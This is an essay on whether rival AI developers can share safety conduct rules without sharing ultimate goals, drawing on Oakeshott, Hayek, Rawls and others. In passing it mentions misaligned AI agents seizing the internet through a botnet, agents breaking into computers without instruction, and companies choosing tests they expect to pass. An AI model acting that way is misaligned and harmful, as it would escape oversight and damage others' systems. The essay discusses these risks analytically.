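# Whether Rival AI Developers Can Share Conduct Rules Without Sharing Ultimate Goals

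## The companies, their stated purposes and the rules at issue

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; xAI, which makes Grok and is now called SpaceXAI; and DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. They compete for customers, staff, computing power and investment. Since 2023 several of them have also signed common promises about how they will build and release their models, but they give different accounts of the purpose of that work and of safety within it.

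The companies' promises are mostly conduct rules, which limit how a company acts but not what it aims for. For example, a company can follow the rule "Test a model before you release it" whether it hopes to cure cancer or to please its shareholders. An ultimate goal is the final purpose a company states for its work, including its work on safety. A voluntary commitment is a public promise of conduct that no law required. Most frontier developers have also written a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its framework alone, whereas in industry self-regulation competing firms set rules for themselves as a group, usually through a trade body.

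Three common promises matter most:

- 2023: seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to have their systems tested before release.
- 2024: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which Anthropic lists among its own undertakings, and promised to publish safety frameworks.
- 2026: in September the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

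### The rule, the reason and the end

One rule at issue is that a company tests a model before releasing it. An outsider with enough access can check whether the company followed the rule. Its usual purpose is to prevent misuse, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid should not reach the public without safeguards. Companies with different ultimate goals could all run the same tests for this purpose. One may want to prevent misuse because a catastrophe would destroy human empowerment, and another because its country would lose an advantage over a rival state. A company devoted to scientific knowledge would fear the setback to research, and one devoted to profit would fear losing its customers.

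Meta's position shows that the reason for a rule can still shape it. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. He also says there, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*, that Meta's independent board will have the authority to approve safety criteria for model releases and to review compliance. This release rule is much like those of his rivals. But he argues that restricting AI capabilities to prevent misuse pushes the world towards centralisation. He would rather spread the models widely and regulate the physical production of harmful materials more tightly. He also proposes that frontier developers give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved part-way through training) so that officials can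 protect critical infrastructure without delaying public access.

Meta and a company worried chiefly about misuse might both agree to show a model to outsiders before release. They would probably discover their disagreement when a test went badly. The company worried about misuse would expect to hold the model back, while Zuckerberg's checkpoint proposal gives defenders a head start and lets the release go ahead on time. Both companies can sign a rule that requires only testing before release because it does not specify what follows a bad result.

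Some promises between rivals do depend on their goals. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. To apply this promise, OpenAI must judge what the other company values. The promise would be useless between two companies that each thought the other's purpose mistaken, but they could still keep a rule about testing.

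### What it means to share a rule

Companies can share a rule by signing the same text, behaving the same way, or accepting the same reason for it, and they can do any one of these without the others.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, meaning to deliberately limit how fast capabilities advance. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Many added personal comments, which show that they supported the same text for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on slowing a deadly race. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking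 Machines signed because the statement helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the measures would work only internationally and warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

This is decent evidence that people at rival companies can sign the same sentence for different reasons, but weak evidence about conduct rules, because the sentence asks a government to act. Signing it did not require anyone to stop a training run, and the signatories' employers did not sign.

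Companies can also come to behave alike without signing anything. Amodei describes this happening through what he calls a "race to the top." When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. They can adopt it to attract good people without sharing Anthropic's purpose or even its worry. The account is plausible, but it reflects well on the company Amodei runs, and he does not name the practices or say how many companies adopted them.

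A more basic difficulty with shared behaviour is that rivals cannot easily see it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This difficulty is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

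Agreeing on the reason for a rule is harder for rivals than agreeing on the rule, and outsiders have little evidence of such agreement beyond what executives say. The executives' stated concerns partly overlap. Amodei fears loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named two dangers, that humanity could lose control of the future to AI and that too few people could hold extraordinary power. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he did not want any single country or laboratory to accumulate outsized power. He shares Amodei's concern about loss of control, and his concern about concentrated power sounds similar to Zuckerberg's, although Zuckerberg draws different conclusions from it.

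### What the companies say their work is for

The companies have published short descriptions of themselves. OpenAI's is on its *About* page, Anthropic's is in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Google DeepMind's is in *Finding humour in AI* (a page about a comedian that also states the laboratory's mission), SpaceXAI's is in *Understand the Universe*, and DeepSeek's is on its card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Meta's nearest equivalent is Zuckerberg's essay.

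| Company | What the work is ultimately for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | "the long-term benefit of humanity" | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | "to benefit humanity" | Google DeepMind |
| Meta | "individual empowerment" and invention | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | "accelerating human scientific discovery" | SpaceXAI |
| DeepSeek | "making AGI a reality" | DeepSeek |

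OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their purposes in nearly interchangeable terms, but "benefit" is vague enough to cover most of what anyone might want, so the resemblance shows less agreement than it seems to. Stated purposes can also exaggerate differences. SpaceXAI emphasizes discovery, but it also says that it builds AI to advance human comprehension and capabilities, which is one way of benefiting humanity. DeepSeek's card is the barest, presenting AGI as the goal without specifying whom it is for or mentioning safety.

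If two chief executives would stop disagreeing once they accepted the same forecast of what the next few models will do, their disagreement is about the size of the risk. Otherwise, it is about their goals.

Much of the public argument between Anthropic and Meta appears to be about risk. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Zuckerberg, in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. Better evidence about what AI agents can do should, in principle, bring these views closer.

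The companies would still differ in other ways even if they agreed on a forecast. Zuckerberg holds that there is no single objective answer to how people define the best life, and that people should therefore decide what matters in their own lives. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence, or a small set of experts in charge of one, should decide what is best for humanity. Test results have no bearing on that view. Developers would also still differ over national advantage. Amodei does not want to leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers and Zuckerberg wants to protect American leadership, so the two American rivals have fairly similar aims here. A Chinese developer could hardly share those aims, though it could run the same safety tests.

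Companies that share a goal can still adopt different rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which is very close to Meta's language. They conclude that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whereas Zuckerberg concludes that everyone should have superintelligence, and soon. A company can also change how it weighs its own goals. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) lists empowerment and resilience among five principles and says he can imagine periods when OpenAI would trade some empowerment for more resilience.

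These purposes are the ones the companies state, and they may not be the ones that govern decisions. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter, pays for the computing power that the essay describes. This gives Meta an interest that the essay leaves out, though it does not make the essay insincere, since a company can earn money from one thing and want to use it for another.

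xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to some public good alongside profit, and had dropped that status by May 2024, according to Quartz. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic both have the status today. Its loss proves nothing about xAI's motives, though it removes one legal support for the stated purpose. For DeepSeek the available evidence points away from money. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company was not competing for consumer traffic or enterprise revenue. The report rests on a circulated transcript, and investors are an audience a founder may wish to impress.

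### Why waiting is expensive

Whatever their ultimate goals, the companies have to stay in business to pursue them, and a rule that slows releases makes that harder. Axios quotes Zuckerberg as writing that technology leads can now be measured in weeks, and that any policy slowing American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. He has an interest in saying so, but if leads are that short, a month's delay could erase one.

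Suppose one company is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and a rule calls for six weeks of testing. If both companies follow the rule, the leader still releases four weeks earlier. If only the leader follows it, the rival releases two weeks earlier and the leader loses its position. Such a rival is a free rider because it enjoys the benefits of others' restraint, such as greater public trust in AI and fewer accidents, without restraining itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by company employees, likewise states that each company and each country faces intense competition that discourages it from slowing down alone.

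Release timing matters because customers can move to a better system when one appears, and because developers spend on computing power long before the income arrives. Altman concedes that it looks odd for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. If a company in that position delays a release, it also delays the income meant to cover the spending.

Developers do sometimes delay their work, and they say that doing so hurts them commercially. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", as quoted by NDTV Profit. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to secure its systems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at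 many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. These are the companies' own accounts, and each company benefits from appearing to have made sacrifices for caution.

According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*, The Washington Post was more sceptical, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down. These releases do not by themselves contradict those calls, because both Altman and Amodei say that pacing does not mean stopping. But they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has slowed at all, since nobody can observe when it would otherwise have released its models.

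A rule that delayed every release by a month would also burden each company differently. Meta can fund its computing from advertising while it tests a model. A developer that depends on model sales and its investors' patience would find the delay harder to sustain. DeepSeek, if the transcript is accurate, is not trying to maximise near-term revenue.

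## The argument that rules can bind people who share no purpose

There is an old argument in political philosophy that people with different purposes can still owe each other the same conduct. It comes mainly from Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), an English philosopher, and Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist. Both wrote about citizens living under a state, not a handful of rival companies, so their conclusions apply to the companies only as far as the companies resemble citizens.

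### Oakeshott's two kinds of association

In *On Human Conduct* (1975), Oakeshott distinguished two ways in which people can associate. In one, which he called an enterprise association, people join to pursue a shared purpose. Cheeseman's *Homo Ludens and Civil Association* (2014) quotes his definition, which includes both "some substantive condition of things to be jointly procured" and a common interest that the members want to keep satisfied. In a bakery, for example, staff must start at four in the morning because the bread has to be ready by seven. The owner could change that rule if she bought a faster oven.

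The members of a civil association share only their rules, and within those rules they pursue their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) illustrates this with an image from Thomas Hobbes, who compared laws to hedges that keep travellers on the road without determining their destination.

Companies, charities and sports teams are all enterprise associations by nature, as Callahan (2025) points out in *Michael Oakeshott Goes Fishing*, and Oakeshott denied ever having disparaged them. So Anthropic and Meta can each pursue its own purpose. Oakeshott's distinction concerns the relationship between them.

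OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they want to benefit humanity, but Oakeshott would not have thought this made them partners in one enterprise. According to Liberty Matters' *Understanding Oakeshott* (2024), he held that "human good" and "common good" are too indeterminate to be purposes. For him, a purpose has to be definite enough that somebody could choose it over something else.

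The rules of a civil association impose what Oakeshott called adverbial conditions, because they qualify how a person does something, as an adverb qualifies a verb. He wrote, for example, that the criminal law forbids lighting a fire "arsonically" but does not forbid lighting fires in general. People can still light one to burn leaves, fire a kiln or cook dinner, and the law applies to all three in the same way.

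He also distinguished a rule from a command. As Law & Liberty's *Michael Oakeshott on the Rule of Law and the Liberal Order* explains, a command tells a particular person to do or not do something in a particular situation, whereas a rule sets a condition on whatever people choose to do. An order from OpenAI's management telling a team to stop a training run on Tuesday is a command, while "No developer may train a model on stolen medical records" is a rule.

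Such a rule binds even people who think it is a bad one. Oakeshott held that a rule's authority depends on where it came from, not on whether it is desirable. Cheeseman gives the example of children playing soldiers who agree that a boy is dead if a pinecone lands at his feet. A boy who dislikes the rule can argue for another one, but if he refuses to play dead, he has left the game. The theory is attractive for rival companies because a company could think a testing rule pointless, or think that its competitors support it for foolish reasons, and still be bound by it.

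Oakeshott also argued that joining an enterprise is compatible with freedom so long as members can leave it. People cannot easily leave a state, so a state run as an enterprise forces them to serve a purpose that others chose. Companies, by contrast, can leave a voluntary pact whenever they like, which keeps them free but makes the pact fragile.

Oakeshott meant both associations as ideal types. He thought every modern European state mixed the two, so a pact between AI companies could also mix them without being incoherent.

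### Hayek's argument from prediction

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, reached a similar conclusion from a different concern, how little anyone knows. In a large society, people depend on strangers whose aims they will never learn, but they can still plan if they know what those strangers will not do. Drivers on their way to a hospital, a casino and a funeral can share a road because each expects the others to keep to their side of it. Hayek called a society governed by such rules a nomocracy, meaning government by general law, a term he took from Oakeshott's teaching. Its opposite, a teleocracy, is organised around a chosen end.

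Hayek argued that rules between strangers are nearly always prohibitions because the best action depends on what a person is trying to achieve. A rule that covers people with different and unknown aims cannot pick out the best action for each of them. It can only exclude some kinds of action and leave the rest to their judgement. He observed that English common law seemed to impose only one positive duty on strangers, the duty to help those in danger on the high seas, and he expected such duties to remain rare because a general rule can hardly specify who must help. His claim does not cover duties that people bring on themselves, for example by signing a contract.

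He also did not think rules should prevent every harm. A customer who takes her business elsewhere may ruin a shopkeeper without wronging him. Rules protect only "legitimate" expectations, meaning those the rules define. By this reasoning, a developer that loses customers to a faster rival has no grounds for complaint unless the two had a rule about release dates and the rival broke it.

The two men differ over why anyone should keep the rules. Hayek justified them by their benefits. He wrote that a rule matters in proportion to the harm it prevents and the probability of that harm if people disregard it. But he did not think people should recalculate the benefits each time. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a single act, so a rule is useful only if people keep it long enough to build their plans on it, including when breaking it would do no damage.

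Oakeshott did not base a rule's authority on its usefulness. In his view, someone who follows a rule because it benefits them is making a prudent calculation, not treating it as a rule. Abel (2014) argues in *The Instrumental Idiom in American Politics* that Oakeshott therefore objected to what a state run for a purpose does to people's relations with one another, as well as to the bad results it may well produce and the mistaken theory of knowledge it may rest on. VoegelinView describes Oakeshott's summary of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* as somewhat dismissive, though his later review of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* was very sympathetic.

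Hayek's version has the advantage of giving AI companies a reason to sign, since knowing what competitors will not do is useful whether a company wants to cure diseases or sell advertising. But if the rule is justified by its benefits, companies can disagree about those benefits. Zuckerberg thinks a month's delay is dangerous, while a company more worried about misuse may think it does little harm. Oakeshott's version closes off that dispute once a company has accepted the rule's authority, but it gives companies much less reason to accept that authority.

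### MacIntyre on rules that have lost their setting

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that rules detached from shared goods stop making sense. In *After Virtue* (1981) he based this view on what he called practices, cooperative activities such as chess, farming or physics that have their own standards of excellence. A practice offers internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in it and trying to do it well. It may also bring external goods, such as money and fame, which they could get in other ways.

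Alasdair MacIntyre imagined an adult who offers a child sweets to play chess and more sweets if the child wins. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he comes to enjoy the strategy and the contest, cheating defeats his own purpose. A developer that tests its models only to reassure customers is like the child who wants only sweets. It could choose tests that it expects to pass, publish the results, and still comply with the wording of a rule that says "test before release".

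MacIntyre also cited Captain Cook's voyages. Polynesians kept strict taboos, including one against men and women eating together, but Cook's sailors could not get an intelligible explanation of what "taboo" meant. MacIntyre suggested that the islanders no longer held the beliefs that had once justified the taboos, and that this was why King Kamehameha II could abolish them in Hawaii in 1819 with so little upheaval. He thought modern moral rules were in a similar condition. A safety promise could also outlast the beliefs behind it. The people who signed it out of alarm might leave the company, their successors might treat it as a formality, and a chief executive might then drop it the first time it becomes expensive.

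Oakeshott accepted that rules grow out of practices and that applying them takes judgement. Even a rule as simple as "no vehicles in the park", an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, requires someone to decide what counts as a vehicle. But he denied that a practice needs a common aim. A language, for example, is a practice that people use for purposes as different as proposing marriage and threatening a lawsuit.

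A defender of common rules can also point out that in MacIntyre's own example, chess, the players need to care about the game but do not need to share a religion or an idea of a good life. Researchers who test models at rival companies might likewise share a practice without sharing an ultimate goal. They could agree on what makes a test honest and be ashamed of a rigged one, even if one company were devoted to discovery and the other to individual empowerment.

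MacIntyre would probably have replied that the researchers do not run the companies. He held that institutions are necessarily concerned with money, power and status, and that these tend to corrupt the practices they support. That seems a fair warning about any rule with a word like "adequate", because a company that does not care about good testing will choose an undemanding reading of it. The warning applies less to a rule such as "do not break into other people's computers", which someone with no interest in computing can understand and keep.

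### Durkheim on what a contract takes for granted

The sociologist Émile Durkheim raised a different objection in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). Herbert Spencer had expected industrial society to hold together largely through free agreements between people pursuing their own interests. Durkheim replied that contracts depend on rules the parties did not make. If a merchant and a shipper agree only on a price and a date, the law settles most of what they left out, such as who bears the loss if the goods burn on the way. The law also makes some bargains unenforceable, even when the parties entered them freely. And the duty to keep contracts cannot itself come from a contract, because that contract would bind the parties only if the duty already existed.

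He also distrusted interest as a bond, arguing that it unites two people only while it lasts and that the same motive can make them enemies the next day. This implies that a pact among AI companies based only on their interest in looking responsible would be weakest when one of them saw a chance to pull decisively ahead. If the companies do keep their word at that point, something outside the pact must explain it, perhaps a habit of honesty or the fear of a court.

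Hayek could have accepted nearly all of this. He thought a rule can exist before anyone has signed it or even put it into words, as long as people already follow it in judging conduct just or unjust. The background that a contract needs is therefore a shared sense of how to behave, which includes keeping promises and not deceiving a trading partner. Merchants of different faiths have traded on that basis for centuries without agreeing on the purpose of life.

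This reply seems right but incomplete. Durkheim showed that agreements need shared morals, but shared morals can require much less common ground than a shared purpose. John Rawls and Cass Sunstein, among others, have asked how much less. Durkheim also thought that such morals come from belonging to a group, and that business had too little group life to produce them. In a 1902 preface, he proposed occupational associations that would set rules for each trade. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that AI research has the beginnings of such an association. It is less clear whether a shared professional conscience would survive a direct order from an employer.

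### Sorting the AI rules

Companies may accept a rule for many reasons, including to protect the industry's reputation, which Oakeshott would have counted as a common interest and therefore as a mark of enterprise association. Sorting rules by what they require is more useful than sorting them by motive. Some prohibit actions, some set procedures, and some demand an outcome.

A rule against accessing computer systems without authority is a prohibition that closely parallels the arson example. A developer's software may log in to other people's machines as often as the developer wants, provided the owners have agreed. DeepSeek and SpaceXAI can both follow this rule without changing their goals.

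AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, complicate this slightly. An agent might break into a computer system without being told to, so a company that wants to follow the rule has to supervise its agents, which is a positive duty. Hayek allowed for such duties when people incur them through their own actions. For example, a farmer who chooses to keep a bull has to mend the fence, whatever his reason for keeping the bull.

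Admitting an outside auditor is a procedure that requires the company to act, so it does not fit Hayek's pattern of prohibitions. It does fit Oakeshott's idea of a condition on a self-chosen activity, like the requirement that a driver hold a licence wherever she is going. The difficulty is how much the auditor may inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions intrusive surveillance as a reason members of a civil association might fault a law. An evaluator embedded in the company comes closer to such surveillance than an accountant who checks the test records once a year.

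The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. She can check whether the company ran the tests it said it would run without considering her own goals or the company's. But to decide whether the company's safeguards are good enough, she must first know how much risk is acceptable, so the procedure then depends on an outcome rule.

A typical outcome rule would be that no company may pass a certain capability threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has proposed similar thresholds. The rule is worded as a prohibition, and a defender of Oakeshott might compare it to a building regulation that forbids opening a theatre until it has enough fire exits.

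The comparison fails because the two rules have different effects when someone disobeys. A theatre with enough exits protects its audience even if the theatre across the street has none. But if five companies stay below the threshold while a sixth crosses it and loses control of its system, the restraint of the five has protected them very little. The rule works only if every company able to cross the threshold holds back, so the companies have to secure its benefit jointly. Averting a disaster in this way is close to what Oakeshott defined as an enterprise.

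In Cheeseman's basketball example, a rule about how many steps a player may take with the ball improves the game, while a rule that nobody may score more than twice, so that the losers do not feel bad, turns the game into a means to something else. A ceiling on capabilities resembles the scoring limit, although preventing a catastrophe is a far better reason than sparing feelings.

Agreeing on what "suffice" means would also be hard. Two companies could accept the same estimate of the danger, say a one per cent chance of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to proceed. One might go ahead because it believes that delay would lead to deaths that new medicines could prevent. The other might think no such benefit justifies the risk. They would then be disagreeing about ultimate goals, which the testing rules had allowed them to avoid.

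A threshold can also single out one company. Hayek noted that a rule for people with a particular fingerprint pattern would be general in form but apply to one identifiable person. A capability limit set just beyond what most developers can build would at first bind only the leader, and every signatory would know which company that was. Oakeshott regarded a law designed to injure particular individuals as a disguised command. A threshold fixed years in advance, before anyone knew who would reach it first, would largely avoid this objection, but its drafters would have to guess which capabilities would matter.

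Oakeshott thought members of an enterprise stay free because they can leave it. But a threshold pact needs every capable company to stay, so its members would want to make leaving difficult or impossible. They would then have a common purpose that nobody may abandon, which is what he feared in a state.

Outcome rules have reasonable defences within this tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that civil laws can redress "public bads" such as epidemic disease and air pollution without turning the state into an enterprise, and a disaster caused by AI would surely be a public bad. Liberty Matters argues that Oakeshott took the word "common" too narrowly. All humans have a common need for oxygen, but they have not joined together to obtain it. In the same sense, rival developers could have a common need to avoid a catastrophe, each for its own reasons.

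These defences make the outcome rule seem less at odds with Oakeshott's view, but they do not remove the need to act together. A better response may be to admit that the rule creates a joint enterprise, but one with a narrow purpose. Villagers of different religions can maintain a sea wall together, though they have to agree that they want to keep the sea out and roughly how high the wall should be. Companies that adopt a capability threshold would similarly need to share a purpose and a tolerance for risk, but they could keep their separate ultimate goals.

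Narrow purposes sometimes expand. In lectures quoted by Law & Liberty, Oakeshott called war the paradigm of a state governed for a single end, because war reduces the range of things a society accepts as good almost to one. If developers or governments came to treat AI as an emergency on that scale, the common purpose could crowd out individual companies' other priorities.

### Who declares and applies the rule

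Even the prohibitions and procedures lack recognised offices to make, interpret and enforce them, which Oakeshott considered essential. His citizens can disapprove of a law and still recognise it because they know who had the authority to make it. When they disagree about its meaning, a judge decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the civil condition emerges only when people also have rules for recognising, changing and enforcing their rules. Oakeshott thought the rule of law would be "a logician's dream" without offices to carry out these tasks.

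A club of AI companies has no such offices. Suppose one company gives outsiders two days with a finished model and calls this testing before release, and a rival protests that two days is a sham. Neither has more right than the other to decide what the rule means. If a new kind of model makes the rule obsolete, the only recognised way to amend it is to persuade every member to sign again. Liberty Matters denies that even universities are civil associations, because they lack the compulsory and authoritative law that the term requires, and a voluntary pact between companies would lack it more plainly.

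Hayek was less strict. He found it hard not to call rules law when people enforce them through effective social pressure or by excluding the offender from the group, and he saw a gradual transition from such rules to a mature legal system. AI companies face some such pressure, since employees can resign and customers can leave. But exclusion is a weak penalty unless the group has something to withhold. A developer expelled from a safety pact would keep its computers and customers and would no longer have to follow the rule.

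The companies could try to create an authority by contract, for instance by naming an arbitrator whose reading of the rules they all promise to accept. Durkheim's point applies here too, because that promise would depend on courts and habits the contract did not create. States face much the same problem with each other, and the political theorist Terry Nardin has extended Oakeshott's distinction to them.

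A national legislature could supply the authority that the club lacks. An American statute would bind OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic whether or not they agreed with it, and American courts would decide what counted as a test. But the statute would not reach everything DeepSeek does in China, so it might slow only American companies.

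## How much agreement a shared rule needs

Where no legislature can bind all rival developers, they will follow a shared rule only as far as they agree on something. Their agreement could be minimal, like a truce between enemies, or nearly complete, like that among monks of one order. Most theories of how rivals can coexist fall between these extremes.

### Rawls's test

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted to know how a democracy can last when its citizens disagree about the purpose of life. He thought a free society would always contain such disagreement, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone loyal to one doctrine. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and later in *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished two kinds of agreement that such citizens might reach.

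A modus vivendi is a settlement that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. Rawls's example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. The negotiators draft it so that neither state would gain by breaking it, and both know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in being known for honouring treaties. Both remain ready to pursue their aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

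An overlapping consensus is agreement on principles that each side supports for its own moral reasons. Rawls imagined three views that all support a constitution with basic liberties. The first is a religious doctrine that holds that faith must be free. The second is a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third belongs to people who have no complete philosophy but think that political values such as fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

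Rawls told the two kinds apart by asking whether a group would still support the agreement after becoming dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both held that a ruler must uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so toleration could last only while neither side could dominate.

Rawls wrote his test for the main institutions of a democracy, but it is easy to apply to companies. Suppose a developer that has always tested its models for three months before release automates most of its research and moves two years ahead of everyone else. If it tested because it feared losing customers, it now has little to fear, since they have nowhere comparable to go. Its rivals also can't retaliate by dropping their own tests, because their models no longer threaten its position. But if it tested because it thought untested models could kill people,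 it now has more reason to test, since its models are more dangerous.

A developer can act from a moral motive and still do the wrong thing, though. Catholics and Protestants who persecuted each other often did so out of duty. A developer convinced that humanity's future depends on its winning might feel obliged to skip the tests. A lead also makes testing easier, because a company two years ahead can spare three months. A company may therefore find the rule harder to follow when it has fallen behind and believes the rule will keep it there. If leads are now as short as Zuckerberg claims, we can learn little from the companies' present conduct about what any of them would do with a lead of years.

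### Whether interest alone could hold

The political theorist Jacqueline Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, objects that Rawls underrated self-interest. She argues that purely self-interested citizens in a democracy can have good reason to keep the rules however power shifts. A party that wins an election could try to cancel the next one, but it would need many people to go along. Citizens who expect to gain from democracy over a lifetime have an interest in resisting, even when the party is their own, because they may need others to defend their rights later. The losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. Basu takes this reasoning from formal models of democracy. It shows what would make a self-interested agreement stable, but not that any actual democracy meets those conditions.

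Basu does not extend this defence to treaties, and she criticises Rawls for treating a democracy like a treaty. A constitution grants power and takes it away, so citizens can allow for those changes when they accept it. States grow stronger or weaker for reasons outside their treaties, and no government stands over them to enforce the terms. AI companies resemble states because their computers and researchers do not come from a safety pact. If one company's lead becomes permanent, the others also lose hope of another turn in front. Her argument is more reassuring when the lead is small and changes hands every few months, since the current leader may be behind next year and would want the rule to survive until then.

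Rawls thought that people who accept an arrangement only as a modus vivendi could come to value it for itself. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil strife, and came to value it over generations. He thought this could happen because few people hold a complete and consistent doctrine. They can grow attached to an arrangement that works before they notice any conflict with their other beliefs, and then adjust those beliefs. By this reasoning, it helps that a mission such as benefiting humanity is vague, because a company can fit almost any sensible rule into it. But toleration took generations to win this support, and frontier developers have been signing common promises only since 2023.

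*Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* argues that even a mature consensus could not secure as much stable moral support as Rawls thought a just democracy requires. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, replies to another critic, John Gray, that Rawls meant the consensus as an ideal to work towards or a standard for judging societies. On that reading, rival AI companies could fall well short of that consensus and still use it to judge which of two pacts is more stable.

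### Agreeing on a rule without the theory

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a rule or a result while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Two judges may both order a landlord to repair a staircase, one because she thinks tenants have a right to safety and the other because he thinks landlords can prevent accidents most cheaply. They can decide the case without settling who is right about the law in general or examining their own deepest grounds. This is less demanding than Rawls's standard, which requires each side to have moral grounds for the principles it accepts.

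Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, credit such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They propose using them in AI policy to bring together scholars who worry mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and scholars who worry about advanced systems that might one day threaten whole societies. They argue that both groups could support many of the same policies. Both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, the first group because criminals could exploit it now and the second because open publication could become dangerous as systems improve. Both might also want limits on technology that covertly shapes what people believe. The first group fears companies that profit from watching and nudging their users, and the second fears that some generation could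 use such tools to fix its values in place indefinitely.

Stix and Maas contrast two groups of scientists as evidence that unity works. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and may have lost influence over policy as a result. Opponents of anti-missile defences kept to concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how often unity works. Companies also differ from scholars because endorsing a rule may require them to hold back a product, while a scholar gives up little by endorsing another school's policy.

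Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Because the parties never examine their disagreement, they do not know which future case will expose it. An early agreement on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. The parties may also think they have agreed when they have only found vague words. For example, a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development leaves everyone free to carry on as before. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying such agreements to specific, actionable policies. A certification scheme with named safety tests would qualify. This advice is sound for dangers people already understand, but it is harder to follow when next year's model may do things nobody has written a test for.

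### Coexistence without convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that people can live together without their values converging at all. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, is about how AI systems should fit into a divided world. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they write in a personal capacity.

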